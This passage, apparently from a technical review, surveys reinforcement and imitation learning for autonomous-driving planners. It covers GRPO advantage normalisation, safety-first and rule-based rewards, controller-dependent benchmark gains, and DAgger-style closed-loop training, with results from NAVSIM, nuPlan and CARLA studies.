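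Zhu and colleagues tested this by editing finished plans. Smoothing the positions in DiffusionDrive version 2's plans removed 70 to 74 percent of the heading jitter on two sets of scenes, but changed the PDMS by less than one point. For Qwen-Drive, they kept the planned path and evened out the speed along it. This nearly halved the largest change in planned speed, but lowered the PDMS by 0.02 points.

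A real car also has a controller, so a jagged plan may do no harm if the controller can smooth it out. But the score then reflects the planner and controller together, so a developer who changes the controller cannot assume that the planner's improvement will remain.

### Gains that reversed with a different controller

Zhu and colleagues tested this risk in WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the car moves. They used 288 scenes that WorldEngine's developers had selected because another planner failed in them. Each scene lasted four seconds, with a new plan every half second. In one version of the test, NAVSIM's controller tracked the plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator set the car to the exact position and speed that the plan gave for half a second later.

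| Planner | PDMS with controller | PDMS with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |
| DrivoR, without → with TOAD | 84.3 → 91.6 | 76.1 → 85.4 |

*Except for DrivoR, each pair gives the score before and after reinforcement learning.*

Reinforcement learning improved the two ReCogDrive models and Qwen-Drive when a controller tracked their plans, but made them much worse with playback. The number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive's car left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller but rose from 26 to 111 with playback. NoRD and TOAD kept their gains with both the controller and playback.

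The reversal seems to depend on repeated planning. When the researchers held Qwen-Drive's first plan fixed for the whole scene, switching from the controller to playback changed its score after reinforcement learning by only half a point. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83 percent of its plans included slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But each new plan tended to raise the predicted speed, by an average of 2.2 metres a second. In one scene, the car accelerated from 5 to 17 metres a second within four seconds and left the road.

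The playback scores do not predict how these planners would drive a real car, which cannot jump to an exact position and speed. The scenes were also short and difficult, and the other road users did not react to the car. Still, the comparison shows that a large gain in closed-loop driving can depend on one way of executing the plans. Zhu and colleagues did not establish which part of the motion caused the reversal, or why NoRD and TOAD avoided it.

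### A red-light reward that lowered the benchmark score

Developers can add an omitted rule to the reward, but the benchmark score may then fall. Xiaomi's engineers report such a case in *DriveZero*. They tested versions of the driving program that receives the true positions of all road users, with a smaller training setup than they used for their main results.

Both versions received the state of the traffic lights, but only one had a reward for obeying red lights. In nuPlan's simulator, that reward cut the violation rate from 3.88 to 2.03 percent, counting only violations in scenes where the human driver had obeyed the light. All six nuPlan scores, which covered three sets of scenes with both replayed and reactive traffic, fell by 1.2 to 3.1 points.

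The nuPlan score has no term for red lights, so the version with fewer violations earned no extra points. That alone would have left the scores unchanged, but they fell. A car that waits at more lights may lose points for progress, although *DriveZero* doesn't break down the scores for this test.

Differences between training runs may also have contributed. In a related test, a version with apparently the same inputs and reward as the one without the red-light term scored 3.5 points higher on one of the six measures, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain. Still, a team choosing between these two versions by nuPlan score would have picked the one that ran red lights almost twice as often.

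In that neighbouring test, giving the program the state of the lights raised all six scores by between 0.3 and 1.9 points, even without a reward for obeying them. This information may have helped the program anticipate what other vehicles would do. Xiaomi left red lights out of the reward for its main program, and its camera-based planner learned to copy that program's driving.

### A model that judges legality

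Rewarding a planner for obeying traffic rules requires reliable information about which rules apply, and many driving datasets lack it. One alternative is to have a vision-language model judge each plan from the camera image. In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a large model score each plan 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 for doing neither. They then trained a smaller, 1-billion-parameter model to reproduce these scores and to judge whether a plan followed its route command.

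The researchers trained a planner on Bench2Drive data with different rewards. With the PDMS alone, its driving score was 55.0 and it succeeded on 25.0 percent of routes. Adding the two learned scores raised the driving score to 57.1 and the success rate to 27.2 percent. These results do not show whether the planner ran fewer red lights, since better route following could also have produced the gain.

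The smaller model gave the same legality score as the large one for 97.6 percent of test plans, but this figure doesn't measure how well either model's scores match traffic law. If the large model often overlooks distant red lights, the smaller one may learn to overlook them too, and the planner's reward will then contain the same error.

The planner's comfort score on Bench2Drive fell from 42.9 before reinforcement learning to 14.8 after training on the PDMS, and to 11.4 with the learned scores added. The PDMS includes a comfort check, but almost every plan passed it in the NAVSIM tests that Chen and colleagues report. This drop is therefore consistent with the threshold and smoothing problems that Zhu and colleagues describe.

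### Highway Code rules in the reward

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) writes rules into the reward as explicit checks. Its planner receives a front-camera image, the car's state and a route instruction, and outputs throttle and steering. It first learned from about 20,000 images by imitating a rule-based driving program in CARLA. During reinforcement learning, it tried four actions for each image, and a simple motion model calculated where each would take the car.

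Software then checked the result against three groups of rules based on the UK Highway Code:

- Speed: the software sets a limit for each of four factors (road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility), and the car must stay below the lowest.
- Following distance: the software multiplies the normal stopping distance by the largest of several factors, such as one for a wet road.
- Priority: the car must begin to slow down in certain situations, such as when a pedestrian is at a zebra crossing or is crossing a road that the car is turning into.

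An action gets +1 for a rule it satisfies, −1 for a rule it breaks, and 0 for a rule that does not apply. The full reward is

R = (average score of the rules that apply) + 0.05 × (share of those rules satisfied) − ‖a − a*‖²

The last term is the imitation penalty, where a is the planner's action and a* is the action of the program it imitates. If two rules apply and an action satisfies only one, the first two terms total 0.025. Satisfying both raises this to 1.05. If satisfying both requires a throttle setting 0.5 away from the program's, on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty is only 0.25, so obeying the second rule still increases the reward.

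This balance is useful when the demonstrations themselves break a rule. On icy roads, the planner kept to the required speed in 43.6 percent of cases when trained only by imitation, and in every case after reinforcement learning. Dagda and colleagues attribute the lower figure to demonstrations that did not always follow the rules.

The best of three GRPO variants raised the overall pass rate from 92.9 to 97.6 percent on about 3,600 images that the planner had not trained on. The other two reached 97.3 and 97.4 percent, but these differences are too small to rank the three variants, given the variation between training runs. The variants differed more in their scores on individual rules.

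| Rule | Imitation only | Standard GRPO | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Priority | −1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

*Average over the images in which the rule applied, from −1 (always broken) to +1 (always satisfied).*

The planner trained by imitation had failed every priority check, although its overall pass rate was 92.9 percent. With the best variant, it passed them all. Following distance improved only slightly, and the violation rate fluctuated between about 8 and 16 percent during training. Dagda and colleagues suggest that the following-distance rule is harder because the required gap changes with road conditions and how the vehicle ahead moves.

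To test each rule's contribution, the researchers removed one rule at a time from the reward and retrained the best variant. Violations of the priority rule rose from 0 to 6.1 percent when that rule was removed. Priority violations also rose when the priority rule stayed in the reward but another rule was removed, to 5.4 percent without the speed rule and 4.4 percent without the following-distance rule. Full compliance therefore seems to have depended on the combination of rules. All three can favour slowing down, so each may have helped teach the planner to slow down as the priority check requires.

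Some of the improvement may also have come from further imitation. The original planner copied its demonstrations poorly, with an average throttle error of 47 percent. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 19 percent, probably in part because of the imitation penalty. The researchers did not train a version with the penalty but without the rules, so it is unclear how much the rules added.

The pass rates also depend on how accurately a separate vision-language model identifies details in each image, such as a wet road or a pedestrian at a crossing. If it misses the pedestrian, the priority rule is not applied, so the planner receives no penalty for driving on in training, and the test does not count a violation. Readers cannot detect such errors from the published pass rates.

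Using the same checks for training and testing creates a similar problem. A car satisfies the priority check when it begins to slow down, whether or not it would stop in time. A planner could therefore learn to slow down slightly near a crossing and still get a perfect score. The score of 1.00 shows that the planner learned to satisfy the check, but it doesn't establish that a pedestrian could cross safely in front of the car.

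The reward leaves out progress, which could encourage excessive caution. When driving straight, the best variant braked in 38.7 percent of cases and accelerated in 4 percent, while the other two braked in about 30 percent and accelerated in about 10 percent. Some of the extra braking may have been necessary, but the study did not measure needless stops or added travel time.

The three rule groups cover only a small part of the Highway Code. None covers stopping at a red light when no pedestrian is present, obeying a stop sign or staying out of a closed road. The test was open-loop and used only simulated images. Dagda and colleagues plan closed-loop tests in CARLA, whose records of collisions and red-light violations could provide a check that was not part of the reward.

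## How reinforcement learning weighs rare and difficult scenes

A reward can include a rule and still fail to teach it. The training algorithm has to turn rewards into changes to the planner, and three difficulties can arise in rare or demanding scenes:

- **No successful sample:** every plan the planner tries fails, so training has no good plan to reinforce.
- **A scaled-down signal:** some plans succeed and others fail, but the algorithm shrinks the difference before using it.
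- **Conflicting objectives:** the planner can earn more reward for one goal, such as progress, by doing worse on another, such as avoiding collisions.

### One GRPO update

GRPO, the method behind AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, repeats the following steps:

1. The planner generates several trajectories for one scene, often four or eight.
2. The reward function scores each trajectory.
3. The software subtracts the group's mean reward from each score.
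4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which gives the trajectory's advantage.
5. Training makes trajectories with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on each update keeps the planner from changing too much at once.

For trajectory i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

The table works this out for three groups of four plans.

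| Rewards | Advantages with the division | Advantages without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.98, 0.98, 0.94 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | +0.01, +0.01, +0.01, −0.03 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.45, +0.45, −0.45, −0.45 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the top row, all four plans are good, but one makes slightly less progress. In the middle row, two plans crash. GRPO gives the slower plan an advantage of −1.73 and each crashing plan only −1, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Without that division, a crash counts 15 times as much as the lost progress.

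The division scales advantages to a typical size of 1 in every group whose rewards differ at all. This is useful when tasks have rewards on different scales. In driving, however, the size of the difference shows how serious the mistake was, and the division removes that information.

If all four plans crash, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the planner learns nothing from the reward. Leaving out the division doesn't help, because the advantages are already zero before it.

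### When every plan fails

If a planner brakes in time on 1 percent of its attempts at a scene, a group of eight plans has a 92 percent chance of containing no success. With 32 plans, the chance is still 72 percent, so solving the problem by generating more plans takes a lot of computation.

Theodoridis and colleagues tested how GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, would affect the ReCogDrive planner, using a version trained only by imitation learning. They inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into the planner's path in 300 NAVSIM training scenes and generated 32 plans for each. In 73.7 percent of the scenes, GRPO would have had no effect because all 32 plans received the same reward. It would have reinforced a safe plan, as judged by the researchers' own collision check, in only 1.3 percent of the scenes, or about four.

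The researchers therefore constructed the missing examples and used them to fine-tune ReCogDrive to brake. Each example kept the recorded path but applied the steady braking needed to stop one metre before the obstacle, up to 8 m/s². For a car travelling at 6 metres a second, 6 metres from that stopping point, the target deceleration was 3 m/s². Showing ReCogDrive the obstacle raised the share of safe plans by 0.5 percentage points before this training and by 41.4 points afterwards.

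ReCogDrive's own reinforcement-learning stage, which used ordinary scenes, raised its PDMS but slightly weakened its reactions to hazards. At speeds below 20 kilometres an hour, seeing a stationary car two seconds ahead raised the share of safe plans by 4.9 percentage points before this stage and by 3.3 points after it. The reward penalised collisions, but the training scenes rarely contained such a hazard.

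Another remedy is to help the planner produce a successful plan during reinforcement learning. *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures* does this with a larger teacher model. When a plan scores below 0.8, the teacher compares it with the human trajectory and writes a report on what went wrong. The planner tries again with the report as extra input. If a new plan scores higher than every plan in the original group, the software adds it to the group, and training makes the planner more likely to produce that plan without the report.

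ELF-VLA reached a PDMS of 91.0, compared with 89.0 for ordinary GRPO. The share of scenes in which every plan scored below 0.8 fell from 2.73 to 1.08 percent. Adding the human trajectory directly to the group raised PDMS only to 89.2. The paper attributes this small gain to the very low probability the planner assigned to the human trajectory, which made it hard to learn from.

ELF-VLA's results also depended on the choice of training scenes. Its training set left out scenes in which the starting model's plans consistently scored well, which reduced 85,000 scenes to 24,000. Training on all 85,000 gave a PDMS of 89.1, and training on a random 24,000 gave 88.9. The gain to 91.0 therefore reflects both the focus on difficult scenes and the addition of successful plans.

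A finer-grained reward can distinguish between failed plans, but it may reinforce one of them. *FIRE-VLA* (2026) uses the reward 1/(1 + e), where e is the mean squared distance from the recorded path. Suppose the human driver turned left and all four plans go straight on, with errors of 99, 99, 99 and 49 square metres. Their rewards are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02. GRPO gives the last plan an advantage of +1.73, although it is typically seven metres from the recorded path. *FIRE-VLA* therefore gives the planner corrective information when all its plans fail.

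*Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* (2026) never gives a positive advantage to a plan that fails the collision or drivable-area check, so the least bad failure is not rewarded. It also gives less weight to groups of repeated failures so that they do not dominate training. The lower weight protects the rest of the planner's driving but reduces what the planner can learn from its hardest scenes.

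The rewards within a group can also become identical as training proceeds. *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about driving scenes, with eight answers per question. Over 500 updates, the share of groups in which all eight answers earned the same reward rose to 100 percent. Some groups were entirely right and others entirely wrong, and GRPO could no longer improve either. Because the task was question answering, the result does not show how quickly this happens with trajectories.

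### Difficulty bias and NoRD

When a group does contain successes, the division causes a separate problem by giving tasks different weights depending on how often the model succeeds. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a study of language models, calls this difficulty bias. It proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean but leaves out the division.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the weights for a pass-or-fail reward. If the model succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and GRPO weights an improvement on that task by

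w(p) = 1 / √(p(1 − p))

GRPO gives a task a weight of 2 when its success rate is 50 percent and about 10 when the rate is 1 or 99 percent. In theory, it therefore weights the easiest and hardest tasks more heavily than those with mixed results.

With the PDMS, easy scenes benefit more because good plans nearly always differ slightly in progress, and the division magnifies those differences. When all the plans crash, they all score exactly zero, so there are no differences to magnify.

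Rawal and colleagues found evidence of this bias when they trained NoRD, the vision-language planner without reasoning traces. They deliberately started from a weak model, trained by imitation on only 80,000 NAVSIM samples. GRPO raised its PDMS from 76.66 to 77.18, while Dr. GRPO raised it to 85.62.

| Measure | Starting model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 76.66 | 77.18 | 85.62 |
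| No at-fault collision | 96.45 | 91.89 | 97.56 |
| Drivable area | 86.37 | 90.12 | 94.92 |
| Time to collision | 90.37 | 80.13 | 93.53 |
| Progress | 71.58 | 80.06 | 79.30 |

Rawal and colleagues generated eight plans for each training scene and compared their rewards. When the eight rewards averaged at least 0.8, they varied little, because the scenes were simple and the model drove them well. Rewards also varied little when they averaged 0.15 or less, because nearly every plan failed, but few scenes had averages this low. Most scenes had mixed outcomes. Rewards varied most in scenes with averages between 0.2 and 0.65, which often involved manoeuvres, such as sharp turns, that the model completed only some of the time.

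During GRPO training, the number of groups averaging between 0.2 and 0.65 hardly changed, while the number averaging close to 1 grew. With Dr. GRPO, those mixed groups improved too. The problem in NoRD was therefore mainly that GRPO gave too little weight to the successful plans the planner already had to learn from.

The table also suggests that the objectives conflict. GRPO raised the progress score by 8.5 points, but the collision score ended up more than twice as far below 100. One plausible reason is that plans in easy scenes differ mainly in progress, so magnifying those differences teaches the planner to drive faster everywhere, even where it should not.

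GRPO did raise AutoVLA's PDMS, by almost nine points. Rawal and colleagues attribute this to a stronger starting model, trained on more than 212,000 samples with reasoning data. A stronger model should produce fewer of the mixed groups that GRPO underweights. But they analyzed groups only for NoRD, and AutoVLA's starting PDMS was only about four points higher than NoRD's. The two planners also differ in training data and use of reasoning, so the explanation remains untested.

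The division may not explain all of NoRD's gain. NoRD's Dr. GRPO training also used different limits for raising and lowering a plan's probability, and dropped the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. These settings could explain part of the gain if the GRPO run did not share them. The choice of algorithm mattered much less in the Highway Code experiment by Dagda and colleagues, where three GRPO variants finished within 0.3 percentage points of one another.

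Dr. GRPO does not remove every bias. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that group averages undervalue rare successes with or without division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a planner succeeds in 5 percent of attempts, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A success is then 0.95 above the true average. But any group of four attempts that contains a success has an average of at least 0.25, so the success can be at most 0.75 above it. Rawal and colleagues attribute some of NoRD's remaining failures to such bias.

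### How Plan-R1 keeps safety penalties large

*Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same division as a problem for rare safety violations. Plan-R1 works from object data, so errors in detecting hazards do not affect its results. It first learns to imitate human driving, then learns from rewards for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping to the speed limit, comfort, time to collision and progress.

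A collision or a departure from the road sets the reward for that moment to zero, which is meant to put safety first. But after the imitation stage, nearly 80 percent of the groups contained no such violation. Rewards within those groups differed only because of factors such as comfort, and GRPO magnified these small differences.

Tang and colleagues show mathematically why violations lose weight. Let C be the reward when no violation occurs, and let a violation set a share α of the rewards to zero. The variance of the rewards in the group is then

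Var(R) = (1 − α) Var(C) + α(1 − α) E[C]²

where E[C] is the average of C. Suppose C averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a quarter of the rewards are zero, the standard deviation of the whole group is 0.39. GRPO therefore divides the rewards in this group by 0.39 and those in a similar group without violations by 0.05. A reward difference of the same size counts about eight times less in the group with violations.

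Their alternative, variance-decoupled GRPO (VD-GRPO), subtracts the mean and divides by the same constant in every group. With their constant of 0.1, the slower plan in the worked example would get −0.3 and each crash −4.5. The ratio between these values is the same as in Dr. GRPO, so the constant only sets how strongly the rewards count relative to the penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model.

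| nuPlan measure | Imitation only | GRPO | VD-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, replayed traffic | 85.61 | 88.65 | 91.23 |
| Overall score, reactive traffic | 82.81 | 88.35 | 90.04 |
| Collision avoidance | 94.83 | 93.87 | 97.32 |
| Drivable area | 94.64 | 96.93 | 97.32 |
| Speed limit | 96.57 | 99.65 | 99.45 |
| Progress | 91.64 | 94.11 | 91.94 |

*The separate measures are for replayed traffic.*

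GRPO improved most aspects of driving but made collisions slightly more common. VD-GRPO reduced collisions but lost most of GRPO's extra progress. The share of groups with a safety violation during training also fell from 6.7 to 4.7 percent.

The drop in collision avoidance under GRPO is weak evidence on its own. All three versions had a comfort score of 99.62, which is consistent with one failure in about 260 scenes. In a test of that size, a one-point drop amounts to two or three more collisions. The improvement from GRPO to VD-GRPO is more convincing because it amounts to about nine fewer collisions.

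Plan-R1 is another case of a scaled-down signal, and removing parts of its reward showed that its objectives also conflict. Without the progress reward, collision avoidance rose slightly to 97.70, but progress fell to 68.95 because the car often drove too cautiously or stayed still. Without the speed-limit reward, progress rose to 98.02, but collision avoidance fell to 94.83 and speed-limit compliance to 92.29. Keeping safety penalties large changes how training resolves these conflicts but does not remove them.

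### Why a detailed reward can trap learning

Conflicting objectives can also stop a planner from learning to drive at all. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) studied this in *CaRL* with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that uses a second network to estimate future reward instead of comparing a group of plans. The planners received the true positions of road users in CARLA and learned from scratch, without first imitating a driver.

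Many driving rewards add up separate terms for speed, lane position and heading. Hand-written rules set the desired value for each, so the planner gets frequent feedback on what to do. Researchers tested one such reward, from an earlier planner called Roach, and found that it could teach the wrong behaviour. A car stopped at a red light earned the full speed reward at every moment. CARLA's lights stay red for much longer than they stay green, so some planners learned to wait through the green light and collect the reward again on the next red.

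Most of these planners eventually started moving on green, but they still approached green lights unusually slowly. Waiting was a local optimum, meaning that it earned less reward than the best behaviour but more than any slight variation on waiting. A planner that has not yet learned to cross the junction safely can lose reward by setting off.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the added terms with a simpler reward:

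reward = (share of the route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − (final penalty)

A penalty factor is 1 if the car follows a rule and less than 1 if it breaks a minor one, for example by speeding. Colliding or running a red light ends the drive and adds an extra penalty of 1. The car can complete its route only once, so it gains nothing by waiting at a green light.

| Driving score in CARLA | 256 samples per update | 1,024 samples per update |
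|---|---|---|
| Detailed Roach reward | 34 | 2 |
| Simple route reward | 21 | 38 |

The detailed reward worked better with small updates because its hints made learning easier. With larger updates, the car stayed still on many routes, where it could earn the position and heading rewards without moving. By the end of training, it had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. The researchers suspect that larger updates average out the random variation that can help a planner escape a local optimum.

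Larger updates allow many simulators to collect experience in parallel. With the simple reward, increasing the training data from 10 million to 300 million samples raised the driving score from 31 to 64. A rule-based program still scored higher, at 73, but it had access to details of each test situation that no perception system could supply.

The lesson may not fully apply to vision-language planners. They can already drive when reinforcement learning starts, so they are less likely to get stuck in a policy of standing still. CaRL also shows only that this combination of reward terms caused trouble, not that every detailed reward does.

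### How RefineDrive corrects its own failures

*RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses both a lack of successful plans and conflicting objectives. The researchers started with a 4-billion-parameter vision-language planner that had learned by imitation on NAVSIM. They ran its plans for the training scenes through NAVSIM's simulator and collected the plans that caused an at-fault collision or left the drivable area.

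The software then prepared a training example from each failure:

1. It used the simulator's records to describe the failure. For a collision, the description gives the time, the type of object and its position in the camera image. For a departure from the road, it gives the time and the side.
2. It searched a collection of human trajectories for one similar to the failed plan, starting with those that had the same general pattern of motion.
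3. It tested each candidate in the current scene, starting with the most similar, and kept the first that passed the collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision checks.

If a plan clips the kerb near the end of a turn, the correction might be almost the same turn with a slightly tighter line. The search does not guarantee the smallest change, because it stops at the first group of trajectories that contains a safe one. Some failures have no correction, because the search finds no safe trajectory in time.

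The planner then learned to produce the description and correction when given the scene and its failed plan. On the road, it would still receive only the scene and produce one plan. This extra training raised the PDMS from 87.7 to 88.6. Using the human driver's actual trajectory as the correction gave 88.2, and using the similar trajectories without the descriptions gave 88.3.

Sun and colleagues next applied GRPO with a reward that puts safety before progress:

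R = 2F + (1 − 0.5F) × S + 0.25 × F × P

F is 1 if the plan passes all three safety checks and 0 otherwise. S, between 0 and 1, measures how much room the plan leaves and how late any violation happens. P is progress. An unsafe plan can score at most 1, while a safe one scores at least 2 even if it makes no progress. When every plan in a group fails a check, the one closest to being safe can still score highest because of S.

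| Training after the corrections | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| GRPO with PDMS as the reward | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| GRPO with the safety-first reward | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

With the PDMS as the reward, GRPO raised progress and lowered the collision score, as it had for NoRD and Plan-R1. The safety-first reward brought the same progress without the loss in safety. Ordinary GRPO does not always lower the collision score, however. In the ELF-VLA experiments, it raised progress while the collision score stayed at 98.5.

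The reward achieved this only after Sun and colleagues had trained the planner on the corrections. When they skipped that step, progress rose to 88.8 but the collision score fell from 98.6 to 97.8. The PDMS still reached 91.2, so most of the overall gain came from reinforcement learning, and the corrections mainly made the planner safer.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which may explain why a safety-first reward was not enough. The reward ranks safe plans above unsafe ones within each group, but after the division, a group of four safe plans that differ slightly in progress influences training about as much as a group in which two plans crash. Combining the safety-first reward with Dr. GRPO or VD-GRPO would test this explanation.

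## What happens outside the training conditions

A planner can encounter conditions missing from its training data in two ways. Its own small errors can take the car to positions the recorded driver never reached, such as half a metre too far left in a bend. The car can also come across something new, such as a road blocked by hay bales. Researchers call both distribution shift, but the remedies differ. Training in a simulator exposes the planner to the positions its own errors lead to. However, someone has to think of obstacles like hay bales and add them to the simulator.

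### How small errors add up

Ordinary machine learning assumes that test examples resemble training examples and don't depend on the model's earlier answers. In driving, the planner's earlier actions affect the situations it faces next, so one mistake can make further mistakes more likely. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the total error can grow with the square of the length of the drive.

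Suppose a drive has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the planner acts wrongly in a share e of the situations that the expert visits. The bound is then

extra cost of imitation ≤ e × T²

With T = 100 (ten seconds at ten plans a second) and e = 0.001, the extra cost can be as high as 10. If each wrong action has a cost of 1, the planner could average ten wrong actions in the 100 steps, compared with the 0.1 expected from its error rate in the expert's situations.

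The average reaches 10 wrong steps per drive only if the mistakes come at the start. An error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10 percent chance of a mistake at the first step and no mistakes afterwards if that step is correct. If a mistake at the first step takes the car somewhere so unfamiliar that every later action is wrong too, a tenth of all drives contain 100 wrong steps. If the mistake is equally likely at every step, the average is about five wrong steps per drive.

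The calculation counts each action as right or wrong, but a planner outputs positions that are always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the worst case is then more severe, because errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in control problems that look harmless. It also proves that imitation avoids this growth if the expert's data is spread out enough. Human driving data is not very spread out in this sense, because drivers stay close to the middle of the lane.

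Accumulated error can also make a car too cautious. *Lao Siji* (2026), which retrains openpilot in reconstructed street scenes, reports that the released model's plans gradually slow towards a stop when each plan affects what the model sees next.

### Correcting the planner where it actually goes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed dataset aggregation (DAgger), the method behind the openpilot turning experiment described earlier:

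1. Train the planner on the expert's drives.
2. Let the planner drive, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the training data, retrain the planner, and repeat.

If the planner's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself is e, the bound becomes

extra cost ≤ u × e × T

where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. With u = 1 and the same values as before, the bound is 0.1 instead of 10.

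Both figures are worst-case bounds, and real planners may do much better. The two error rates may also differ, since the planner's own positions may be harder to drive from than the expert's. The size of u also matters. It is small for sideways drift, because an expert can steer the car back within a few steps. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, as a crash would, u is 100 and the bound is 10 again.

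Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. When they trained a simple steering program only on a human's laps, adding more laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were all much alike. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

### Closed-loop training in reconstructed streets

DAgger needs an expert that can respond to any position the car reaches, which is hard for a human driver. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained program as the expert instead. This teacher learned by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator without images, which gave it a map and the true positions of road users. The camera-based planner then drove in AlpaSim's reconstructed streets, and at each position the teacher supplied the path for it to copy.

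Two planners, VaVAM and LTFv6 (a camera-based version of TransFuser), were tested in 441 scenes not used for training. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or leaves a four-metre corridor around the recorded path. Otherwise, the score rises with the car's progress.

| Further training | LTFv6: scene score | LTFv6: displacement error | VaVAM: scene score | VaVAM: displacement error |
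|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 4.34 m | 3.9 | 6.78 m |
| Imitation of the human driver | 12.8 | 0.60 m | 25.2 | 4.43 m |
| Closed loop, steering back to the human path | 32.9 | 0.75 m | 30.7 | 4.92 m |
| Closed loop with the teacher (OPTED) | 41.8 | 1.67 m | 37.1 | 6.20 m |

*Scene scores are out of 100. Displacement error is the average over three seconds.*

More imitation training brought LTFv6's plans much closer to the human driver's but made its driving much worse, which is consistent with accumulated error. For VaVAM, however, imitation alone accounted for roughly two thirds of the gain, so much of its trouble probably came from AlpaSim's unfamiliar images and scenes rather than its own drift.

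The retrained planners still drove poorly. LTFv6 caused a collision or left the road about every 430 metres, compared with every 230 metres before retraining. It left the road about half as often, but the share of scenes with an at-fault collision rose from 10.2 to 23.4 percent. Da Col and colleagues attribute this rise to the car driving further before failing, and say the distance between collisions was about the same. If so, the retraining helped LTFv6 stay on the road but not avoid other vehicles.

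Neither the scene score nor the teacher's reward has a term for traffic lights. In one selected example, VaVAM stops at a red light after the training, but this doesn't show that it ran fewer red lights overall. The scores also depend on the controller, as did the reinforcement learning gains that reversed under playback. Limiting the combined force of braking and steering raised the retrained VaVAM's score from 37.1 to 50.6 with no change to the planner.

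Alpamayo 1.5, a far larger model trained on far more data, scored 55.2 in the same scenes without OPTED. Closed-loop training is therefore not the only way to get a better score.

### Why a better driver can be a worse teacher

Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, applied the idea to SimLingo in CARLA. Collisions accounted for 53 of the 68 failed Bench2Drive routes they analysed. SimLingo also came close to collisions far more often in these drives than in its training data.

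With ordinary DAgger and the usual rule-based expert, SimLingo succeeded on 66.7 percent of Bench2Drive routes, about the same as before. The expert's plans were part of the problem. When Zhong and colleagues simulated the plans it proposed for the two seconds before a collision, about 30 percent still ended in a predicted collision. The expert followed a fixed route and reacted to danger mainly by braking, sometimes too late.

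They let the expert steer aside as well as brake, and had it take over near the last moment when a collision could still be avoided. They also removed any road user outside SimLingo's camera view from the expert's input, so that SimLingo wouldn't be trained to react to things it couldn't see. With about 51,000 new samples, the success rate rose to 73.5 percent. On Longest6, a set of CARLA routes about ten times as long, the driving score doubled from 22 to 44. Errors have more time to build up on longer drives, so a larger gain there fits the theory.

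The new expert drove worse than the other, with a success rate of 81.8 percent against 92.3 percent. Da Col and colleagues saw a similar result in a separate experiment in which both teacher and student received object data. Their best-driving teacher covered 3.74 kilometres per infraction, but its student covered only 2.08. A teacher that covered 3.17 kilometres produced a student that covered 2.86. They suggest that the better teacher relied on memory of earlier moments, which its student lacked.

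### Self-play

In self-play, copies of the same planner drive all the vehicles in a simulated scene. As the planner changes, so does the traffic around it, and near misses that are rare in human recordings become common. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) combined self-play with DAgger in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, using a teacher with access to the simulator's true state to supply the paths for the planner to copy. They built a simulator called Gigapixel that draws vehicles as plain boxes and lanes as strips, which makes it about a thousand times faster than HUGSIM's realistic rendering. They then retrained only the image-processing part of the planner on real photographs.

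In HUGSIM, self-play raised the driving score of a DrivoR version that outputs a single trajectory from 20.7 to 33.2. It raised the score of the standard version, which ranks 64 candidates, only from 35.7 to 38.5. The self-play planners, unlike the planners they were compared with, had not learned from human trajectories.

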